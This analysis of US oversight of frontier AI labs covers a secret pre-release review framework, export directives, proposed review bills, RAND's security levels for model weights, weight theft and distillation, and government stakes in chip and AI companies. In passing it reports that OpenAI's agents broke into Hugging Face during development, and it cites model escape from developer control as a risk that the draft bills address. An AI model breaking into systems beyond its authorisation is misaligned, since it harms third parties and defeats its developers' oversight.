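In late July it was still unclear how reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether labs could really decline them, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials showed the framework's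 text to selected companies, which weren't allowed to photograph it.

What outsiders know comes from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer limits its employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses it.
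- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.
- Companies should submit something close to the version they plan to release, so that the results apply to the finished product.

The framework excludes open-weight models, which is strange because a review before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The administration may have wanted to keep its promise to support open models, and a review would also burden small developers. In early August, the administration was already considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

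There are good reasons to classify the benchmark, since publishing its hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on them. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure. Semafor reported concerns that unbriefed companies might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) makes a similar point about competition, noting that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A startup can't plan a launch around rules that only its larger rivals have read. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

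### Models after August

Anthropic continued to release its models in pairs. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It released version 5.2 of both models the same way in November.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It was the company's first model to reach its highest level of cybersecurity risk, so it was the sort of model the framework was meant for. But that month, industry sources told Axios they still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review a model, or exactly which models counted. One said the definition amounted to officials telling companies "you know what I mean". Because the rules are so vague, outsiders can't judge how strict any review of Astra was.

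The same report, *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), also noted that the framework lacks a process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training or testing.

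In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. It wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) describes the request as one for a US review before British testing. The UK institute had helped test Fable before its launch, so waiting could deprive the labs of useful outside criticism.

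### How voluntary is it?

Formally, a lab can ignore the framework, which has no penalties and doesn't cover open models. But the leading labs helped write it, and they have reasons to take part. The NSA may know about attacks that a company's testers don't, and a lab that has shared its model with officials is less likely to surprise them after launch.

Critics think the choice isn't real. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, argued in July that power over new models had shifted from the technology companies to the government.

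The critics are mostly right about the largest closed labs. After Commerce used its power once, every other lab knew how quickly it could take a product off the market. Commerce didn't have to win in court or explain the danger in detail. OpenAI agreed to a customer list it disliked while Fable was still offline. OpenAI and Fable's developer were also exploring stock market listings that summer, and investors dislike a product that can suddenly be taken offline.

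But the threat has limits. When Fable was removed, American customers lost a product they were paying for, and Stamos called the removal about the dumbest thing the administration could do if it wanted to beat China. Commerce reversed itself in less than three weeks. Another lab might sue, and a judge might decide that access to a chatbot isn't an export. The voluntary review doesn't apply to developers that release open weights, so they have less to fear from it, although Commerce could still try to restrict their exports before publication.

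Secrecy makes all this harder to assess. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the June order, the Federation of American Scientists argued that people shouldn't have to trust institutions about AI's high-stakes outputs without evidence they can verify. The same could be said of the reviews, since the public can't currently compare how officials treat one lab with how they treat another.

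### Proposals for a real blocking power

Two bills would replace this mixture of requests and emergency powers with a legal process. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require a 30-day NSA review, extendable by 30 days, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft since at least October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico.

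| Means | Who decides | When it applies | The developer's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | NSA selects the models; several agencies review them | Cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Decline to take part |
| Export directive | Commerce secretary | Commerce sees a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Apply for a license or negotiate |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce rules | Before a covered model's first release or after major changes | Carry out the NSA's recommendations, or release if the government misses its deadline |
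| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Contest the request in court |

Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency or official from suspending a model. That would protect the company from another surprise order, but the draft sets a high standard of proof, requiring an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials might not have met that standard with Fable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Gottheimer's bill would let officials act before anyone can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, but it would also give the NSA great power over release dates.

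On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development, not only the release, of models too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted stronger risk assessments for models that labs use internally. Anthropic had voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

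### Compared with the scenarios

*AI 2027* correctly predicted that a lab would tell officials in Washington about its model's hacking abilities, and that those abilities would frighten them. But in the scenario, the government responds by protecting the lab and helping it stay ahead of China. It doesn't stop OpenBrain from selling a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public in July 2027. Aschenbrenner also said little about recalling a commercial chatbot.

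The real administration took a successful product away from one of the country's leading labs, even though there had been no theft or publicly known attack using the model. It could accept the loss partly because American customers could still use OpenAI's and Google's models when Fable went offline. The government in *AI 2027* has no comparable substitute for OpenBrain.

The June framework would have done little about Agent-2, which OpenBrain never planned to release. The framework's 30 days count back from the date a developer plans to share a model with partners, and a lab that keeps its model in-house has no such date.

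Export controls could restrict a lab's internal work more than the framework does. Because Lutnick's directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, a similar letter about an unreleased model could bar many of a lab's researchers from working on it. The security clearance requirement in *AI 2027* has a comparable effect, but OpenBrain's staff get two months to obtain clearances, while Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes.

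## Who decides how well a lab guards its models?

Labs decide almost everything about their own security, except when they volunteer a model for review under the August 2026 framework. The lab then keeps the model in a high-security environment while officials examine it. Congress has told the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI suppliers, but the rules will apply only to AI that the Pentagon acquires.

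### RAND's five levels

A well-run company can keep out most criminals, but a foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop because it can work on one target for years, bribe or threaten employees, and tamper with equipment before the company receives it. RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal them. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

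RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers a system could probably stop. The resource estimates in the table come from *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027* that restates RAND's definitions.

| Level | Meant to withstand | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
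| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 experienced people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

Each level adds measures to the one below. At SL2, a lab encrypts its weights and keeps them on servers instead of employees' laptops. At SL3, authorized staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the lab runs a program to detect insider threats. SL5 requires a completely isolated network for the weights and hardware that can't communicate with most other devices. RAND said these lists were guidance, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a lab that claims to be at SL3 is relying on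 its own assessment.

Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which sets out five similar levels for protecting them, notes that an employee can pass on some secrets in a brief conversation.

### What the scenarios expect

Dean made RAND's levels more precise for *AI 2027*. In his version, a lab reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the attacker matched to that level from stealing its best model's weights within two months. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, mainly because roughly 1,000 employees could work with the weights, and thought Google might be at level 3.

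He expected the leading lab to stay at level 2 until 2026, then reach level 3 by restricting the fast internet connections out of its data centers. This works because the file is so large, but the restrictions have to be tight, since a thief with two months to copy 2 terabytes needs only about 0.4 megabytes per second, roughly the data rate of a streamed film.

In the scenario, the government steps in after China steals Agent-2. Dean estimated that even a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5. He expected researchers to move to isolated sites, in addition to the clearances and the officials on OpenBrain's security team. The number of employees with access to the latest secrets would fall from about 2,000 to 200, and then to around 100. He still thought at least one of those 200 would probably be a spy or under a foreign state's control. He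 started by assuming that 0.5 percent of staff were compromised, roughly the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees.

Aschenbrenner wanted the government involved much sooner. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called for:

- data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, including those that only run finished models
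- researchers working in rooms built for handling classified information
- approval from several people before anyone runs code
- constant attempts by the NSA or a similar agency to break in

He thought companies could stop ordinary economic espionage on their own, as some secretive trading firms do. But a security expert told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made that its top priority. In informal polls at Dean's security workshops, most participants expected that labs would need government help to reach SL5.

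### The Gladstone report

In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), based on a year-long investigation. Harris and Harris concluded that every frontier lab in the United States was "almost certainly" penetrated by China. They had interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers, and visited a data center with former special forces operators.

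Many of their findings concerned sabotage, which RAND's levels don't cover. One of the operators described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months. Electrical transformers and other essential parts often come from China, which could hide surveillance or sabotage devices in them. A lab that fully protected its weights could therefore still lose the ability to train a model.

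A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. He said managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them. An outside expert estimated that labs would need a massive investment and at least a year and a half to two years to reach SL4. SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. By that estimate, a lab that started when the report came out would reach SL4 between late 2026 and spring 2027 at the earliest.

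Harris and Harris wanted the NSA to work directly with every frontier lab and the government to send the labs regular intelligence about threats. Their evidence is hard to assess, because most of their sources are anonymous and they blacked out many technical details. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a precise description of a cheap attack would help attackers. But it means readers have to trust Harris and Harris on their most alarming claim, that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights.

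### Known thefts and attempts

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom the Justice Department charged in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. He copied more than 500 confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips and data centers. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding took the files using an ordinary employee's access, from the company that *Situational Awareness* described as perhaps the best protected of the labs.

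Outsiders have also broken in or tried to. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions, but reportedly didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models. In 2024 OpenAI reported that a China-based group had unsuccessfully targeted its employees with phishing emails. Labs keep their weights on the servers of large cloud companies such as Microsoft, which has also been breached. Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave them access to customers' data, and Russian hackers stole emails from Microsoft executives.

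People have leaked weights, too. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and no one has shown that a foreign intelligence service was involved in either leak. None of these public cases involves a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. That is limited comfort, because national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

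### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights. It sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. Labs use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, but their terms of service forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

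In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo that described distillation of American models as an industrial-scale campaign, run mainly from China. He said the administration would share information with American labs, help them coordinate their defenses and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The memo gave the labs no new duties. Stronger protection for weights wouldn't stop distillation, because the attacker needs only the answers that any customer can get.

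### Guidance and rules

Most federal measures on lab security are advice or offers of help, like the Action Plan's items on theft. In 2024 the NSA and its partner agencies published guidance on deploying AI systems securely, mainly for organizations that run models built by someone else. It recommends isolating the place where weights are stored. CAISI's predecessor drafted voluntary guidelines that advise developers to consider the risk of theft. CAISI has found security flaws in OpenAI's products, which OpenAI then fixed, but checking a chatbot for flaws is different from inspecting how a company stores its weights.

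Congress went further in the defense authorization act of 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for the AI it uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy must cover risks such as jailbreaks, unauthorized access and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) also calls for a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August 2026. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a separate provision that gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing AI models, including their security.

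US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters most to the labs. It requires the defense secretary to write a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires and to make suppliers follow it. The framework covers theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chains. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to what the government's own national security systems have. But the secretary also has to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

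Section 1513 set no deadline for the framework or the rules, only for a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026 (*CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2026). The Pentagon is supposed to build on its cybersecurity certification program for contractors, which began with a law for fiscal year 2020 and took until autumn 2025 to finalize. At that speed, the AI rules would arrive after the dates in most of the scenarios.

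| Measure | Binding on | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan's security items | No lab | Nobody checks the labs |
| NSA and CAISI guidance | No lab, unless a contract requires it | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| White House memo on distillation | No lab | Nobody checks the labs |
| Section 1512 | The Pentagon, for AI it uses | The Pentagon |
| Section 1513 | The Pentagon's AI suppliers, once rules exist | Probably the Pentagon's certification program |
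| August 2026 review framework | Labs that volunteer a model, during the review | The reviewing agencies |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | California's attorney general |

California's law is the broadest of these because it applies whether or not a lab sells to the government. It requires safety frameworks that cover the protection of unreleased weights, but developers choose the level of protection.

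A lab that falsely certified its security to the Pentagon could face action from the Justice Department. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 between the department and contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without meeting them.

### Why a contract may protect only part of a lab

Section 1513 applies to an AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and to the components used to develop it, including weights, training data and algorithms. If the Pentagon buys a model that a lab also sells to the public, the rules could cover the shared weights and much of the research behind them. A lab could try to limit that reach by building a separate government version on separate servers. The rules must also be "narrowly tailored" to the technology each supplier handles, so a lab could more easily argue that they don't cover the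 rest of its work.

The biggest gap in coverage is for models that a lab keeps for its own researchers. OpenBrain never sells Agent-2, so a rule like Section 1513 would cover it only if it counted as a component of something the Pentagon had bought. A spy would look for the least protected copy, and the most valuable model may be one that no customer has seen. OpenBrain's fictional contract avoids this problem because officials write terms that cover the whole company.

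The Pentagon's procurement regulations don't automatically apply to the "other transaction" agreements that the labs signed in 2025. Congress accounted for this by letting the defense secretary take "other similar action", so he could add the same terms to those agreements one by one. But if a lab stops selling to the Pentagon, he has no agreement to amend. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon gave up its easiest way to impose security rules on the company whose Mythos models had alarmed Washington.

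### What the labs say about themselves

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It said they were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not highly sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That is close to RAND's SL3. In its February 2025 safety framework, Google recommended SL4 for future models that could fully automate AI research, but warned that such measures would do much less good if other labs didn't adopt them.

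Outside estimates of lab security are rough. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to be able to deploy SL5 by 2028. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well behind. She based this on her own dealings with the companies rather than an audit. There is now a draft standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but labs can ignore it.

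### Should the government impose security?

The main argument for compelling labs to guard their models is that most of the harm from a theft would fall on others. If China stole a model that could automate AI research, the lab would lose some of its commercial lead, while the country might lose a military advantage and the time to make later models safe. A lab that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind one that doesn't, and a rule that applied to every lab would remove that disadvantage. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a 10 percent slowdown could hurt a single company but would be worthwhile for the country if every lab accepted it, because the alternative is to have everything stolen.

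His 10 percent is an illustration, and the real slowdown could be much larger. Researchers at the labs share ideas freely and run many experiments, and strict secrecy stops them from learning what colleagues have found. Thiergart, who wants SL5, thinks the government's usual way of dividing up information would reduce the labs' productivity too much. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that state-proof security would also slow safety research a lot. Aschenbrenner answers that the government will eventually demand a crackdown anyway, and that labs will lose less time if they tighten security gradually than all at once in a crisis.

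Foreign staff are the hardest problem. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at one leading lab were born abroad. If only American citizens with security clearances could work on frontier models, the country could lose more from the departure of talent than it gained from better secrecy, and some of those researchers might go to work for competitors overseas. The export directive of June 2026 briefly raised this problem at Anthropic, because it covered the company's own foreign employees.

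Harris and Harris would instead vet foreigners individually and expand a program that lets national laboratories give some of them limited access. They also warn that China puts pressure on people with relatives there, including US citizens. Vetting based on that concern can easily become discrimination. The Justice Department ended its "China Initiative" against economic espionage in 2022, after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. Ding's conviction shows that the concern is real, but limits on what any one employee can copy would work against a thief of any nationality.

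Some people doubt that officials would protect models better than the companies do. Hackers once stole 22 million security clearance files from the government, and RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. But the government knows more about how states attack, and it can vet staff and prosecute leakers. Officials could sensibly set the security standard and test labs against it, while the labs run their own systems. Clearances also give officials or managers a way to remove people they dislike, though, as OpenBrain does with employees who sympathize with AI safety.

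Incentives could replace some of the compulsion. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach SL4 or SL5. IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, published a proposal for a national sprint toward SL5, written by researchers behind the RAND report. Subsidies would weaken the objection about cost, and labs could start on the slowest work, such as new data centers, before Congress or the Pentagon settled on any rules. But a lab that thought it was months from AGI might still turn down the incentives to avoid the delay.

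## Has the government become an owner of AI companies?

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a frontier lab giving the government shares, though the Trump administration had discussed taking them. In August 2025, the administration took shares in the chipmaker Intel in return for government funding, and by December 2026 it had taken stakes in dozens of other companies.

### The Intel stake

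The Biden administration awarded Intel up to $11 billion, mostly to build chip factories. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration held back the rest. In August the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in exchange for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. About $5.7 billion of the money came from CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

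Intel issued the shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. Trump announced that the United States had "paid nothing" for shares worth about $11 billion. He meant that the deal needed no new money, since the government had already promised Intel the $8.9 billion. In return, Intel got the money at once, and the government gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid or to share in profits from it.

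The stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder but gave it little formal power. It has no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. It also promised to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. A warrant lets it buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business within five years.

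Intel's directors had little time to consider the deal. In early August, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan met Trump on 11 August, and on 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, made the offer by phone. According to Intel's notes of the call, which became public through a shareholder's lawsuit, Shapiro told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but that refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict (Attack of the Fanboy, *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, relaying a WIRED report). According to board papers quoted in Primack (2026), *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, he also told Intel to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration".

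The shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Intel's directors in April 2026 for giving in to what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that there was some negotiation and that the deal helped the company. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. By April 2026 the government's stake was worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

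### A share of chip sales to China

The administration also asked for a share of chipmakers' revenue. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, which required export licenses. Trump said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked him to ease the restrictions (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, NPR).

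The payments are legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control statute forbids fees for considering a license application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exporters because it didn't match the services they received. The administration could argue that the companies agreed to pay voluntarily, though a company that can't sell its product without a license has little choice. Nvidia and AMD wanted the licenses, so they had no wish to sue.

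Nvidia told investors later that August that the government had not issued a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip in China in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. The next month the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, so if they pass through the United States on their way to China, the government can tax them as imports, which the Constitution doesn't forbid.

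The H200 arrangement had raised no money by May 2026 because Nvidia had not sold any H200s in China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China*. Paisner has also sued Nvidia's directors over both payments. Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed that it would follow federal regulations and never entered an illegal agreement.

### Forty-one companies

The government's stakes in Intel and the other chipmakers are part of a much larger portfolio. The Cato Institute counted 41 companies in which the second Trump administration had taken stakes (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). The Council on Foreign Relations counted 49 announced investments worth $30.8 billion (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*).

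Most of the best-known holdings are in minerals, metals and chips. The Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which makes rare-earth magnets. The Energy Department let Lithium Americas postpone loan payments in return for the right to buy 5 percent of the company. The Commerce Department arranged to take about 2 percent of GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker. The White House says the investments secure supply chains and bring production back to the United States, a purpose that suits mines and factories better than AI labs.

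### Proposals for the labs

The idea of public shares in the labs came partly from OpenAI, which first raised it with the administration in 2025. In an April 2026 policy paper, the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to households. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) compares this to the dividend Alaska pays its residents from oil money.

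On 1 June Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed making the leading AI companies transfer 50 percent of their shares to the government, with the money going to health care, education and housing. Four days later Trump confirmed reports that his officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he and Sanders weren't that far apart on the economics (Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Unlike Sanders's proposal, the transfers Trump's officials were discussing would be voluntary.

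The cabinet disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them to fund "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a state-owned sovereign wealth fund. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, published in mid-June, reported that they had not decided and that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its equity to a US fund (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Less than a week earlier, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

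| Proposal | How the public would get shares | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's stakes | Companies give them up voluntarily | No announced agreement |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | A public fund invests in AI companies | Still a company's policy proposal |
| Altman's 5 percent | Each leading developer contributes | No announced agreement |
| Sanders's 50 percent | A statute requires the transfer | Not enacted |

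Private investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5 percent stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. In September Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the same stake worth $70 billion. Split among roughly 340 million Americans, the stake would be worth about $125 or $206 per person. A fund that paid out 4 percent of that value each year would give each person between $5 and $8 from OpenAI. By comparison, Alaska paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's 50 percent would be worth $426 billion or $700 billion, but at the same payout rate it would still give each person only $50 to $82 a year.

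Even those payments would be hard to make. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he doesn't expect the labs to pay normal dividends for a very long time, because they spend their money on growth. Until then, a fund would have to sell shares to pay anyone. If the government had to buy its 5 percent of OpenAI, it would need nearly five times what it gave Intel. A gift would avoid that expense, but existing shareholders would own less of the company and might sue the directors who approved it, as Paisner did. Under Sanders's plan, companies would probably argue that the forced transfer takes property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires.

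### What a shareholder can control

Ordinary shareholders elect directors, vote on major decisions such as mergers, and receive any dividends. The directors choose the executives, who decide what the company builds. A government with 5 or 10 percent of the votes can't order a lab to delay a model, and it normally has no right to see the model's weights or safety tests.

The United States owns a tenth of Intel but has promised to cast nearly all its votes as Intel's directors recommend. It therefore has less control than Trump claimed when he said that the country "fully owns and controls" the stake. A small stake would give the government even less influence at some AI labs. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so he could outvote the government and all other shareholders combined. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring let its nonprofit foundation appoint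 the company's directors.

A *golden share* gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. The administration got one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or transfer production abroad, among other things. According to a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore, the share gives Trump personal power over these decisions. The administration reportedly used the share in September 2025 to stop US Steel from ending production at a plant in Illinois.

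A golden share in a lab could let officials veto the release of a new model, the transfer of weights abroad or a merger with a competitor. It would give them more control over dangerous AI than a 40 percent stake without veto rights. But officials could only use it to block decisions, not to make a lab fix its security or train a particular model. The government was able to demand a golden share in US Steel because a foreign buyer needed its approval, and it has no such leverage over a lab that isn't for sale.

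### How Trump helped reinstate Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the administration influenced who would run Nvidia without owning any of it. Huang resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a technology executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the intelligence link, and Huang later told House investigators that he didn't believe it either. Nvidia's board initially said it didn't plan to bring him back.

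Trump, Vice President Vance and other officials lobbied the board over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, according to the Wall Street Journal. Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* relays a Semafor report that Trump personally dialed into a board meeting. The directors unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced them".

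Nvidia's announcement confirmed part of this account. The board said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Trump told the Journal that he had given the board a much more valuable assurance. According to Osmonbekov, he told the board that if Huang came back, his administration wouldn't penalize Nvidia for any breaches of securities law or export controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces securities law, was investigating the company at the time.

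Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* reports that Trump feared both that a Chinese company might hire Huang and that Huang's departure was hurting the stock market. Trump also had money at stake, with disclosed Nvidia holdings worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says outside firms manage his investments automatically and he can't influence them.

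The next day Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. On 1 December Semafor reported that White House officials wanted people to take the idea seriously, though Trump hadn't raised it with the company. Political Wire's *Trump Serious About Nvidia Stake* (2026) quotes part of the report. There was no public plan for the stake's size or how the government would get it. Nvidia has no comparable unpaid CHIPS Act grants to exchange for shares. Trump also worried on CNBC about accusations of insider trading. Primack expects that a deal would face scrutiny in Congress, where members of both parties are frustrated with Huang and the White House.

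### National champions

On 15 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen companies "national champions" in AI, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The label was meant to help American companies compete with Chinese ones for sales abroad. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* described benefits such as faster export licenses and access to federal financing.

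The following day Commerce announced the first selections for its American SI Exports Program, which offers the same kinds of help. This was probably the plan the Journal had described, though published accounts of the selections don't use the "national champions" label. Commerce chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The government takes no shares under the program and guarantees no contracts, but the program gives the chosen companies another reason to stay on good terms with Commerce, which also decides who gets an export license. If Anthropic were selected, Commerce would be promoting a company that another department had labeled a supply-chain risk.

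### The case for and against public shares

Supporters of government ownership want the public to share in what AI earns. If AI replaces many workers, more of the economy's income will go to shareholders and less to people who live on wages. A tax on profits raises little from a company that spends everything it earns on new data centers, but the company's shares can gain value before it makes a profit. The government's Intel stake shows how large such gains can be, although share prices can also fall.

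Trump also expects people to like AI more if they benefit from it (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). A shared interest could make officials more willing to help labs with electricity and permits, and labs more willing to share information, but it could make officials less careful. In June 2026 Commerce took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. If a fund run by Commerce had owned part of Anthropic, the department would have reduced the value of its own investment. If the fund had owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, people could reasonably have suspected the department of helping OpenAI.

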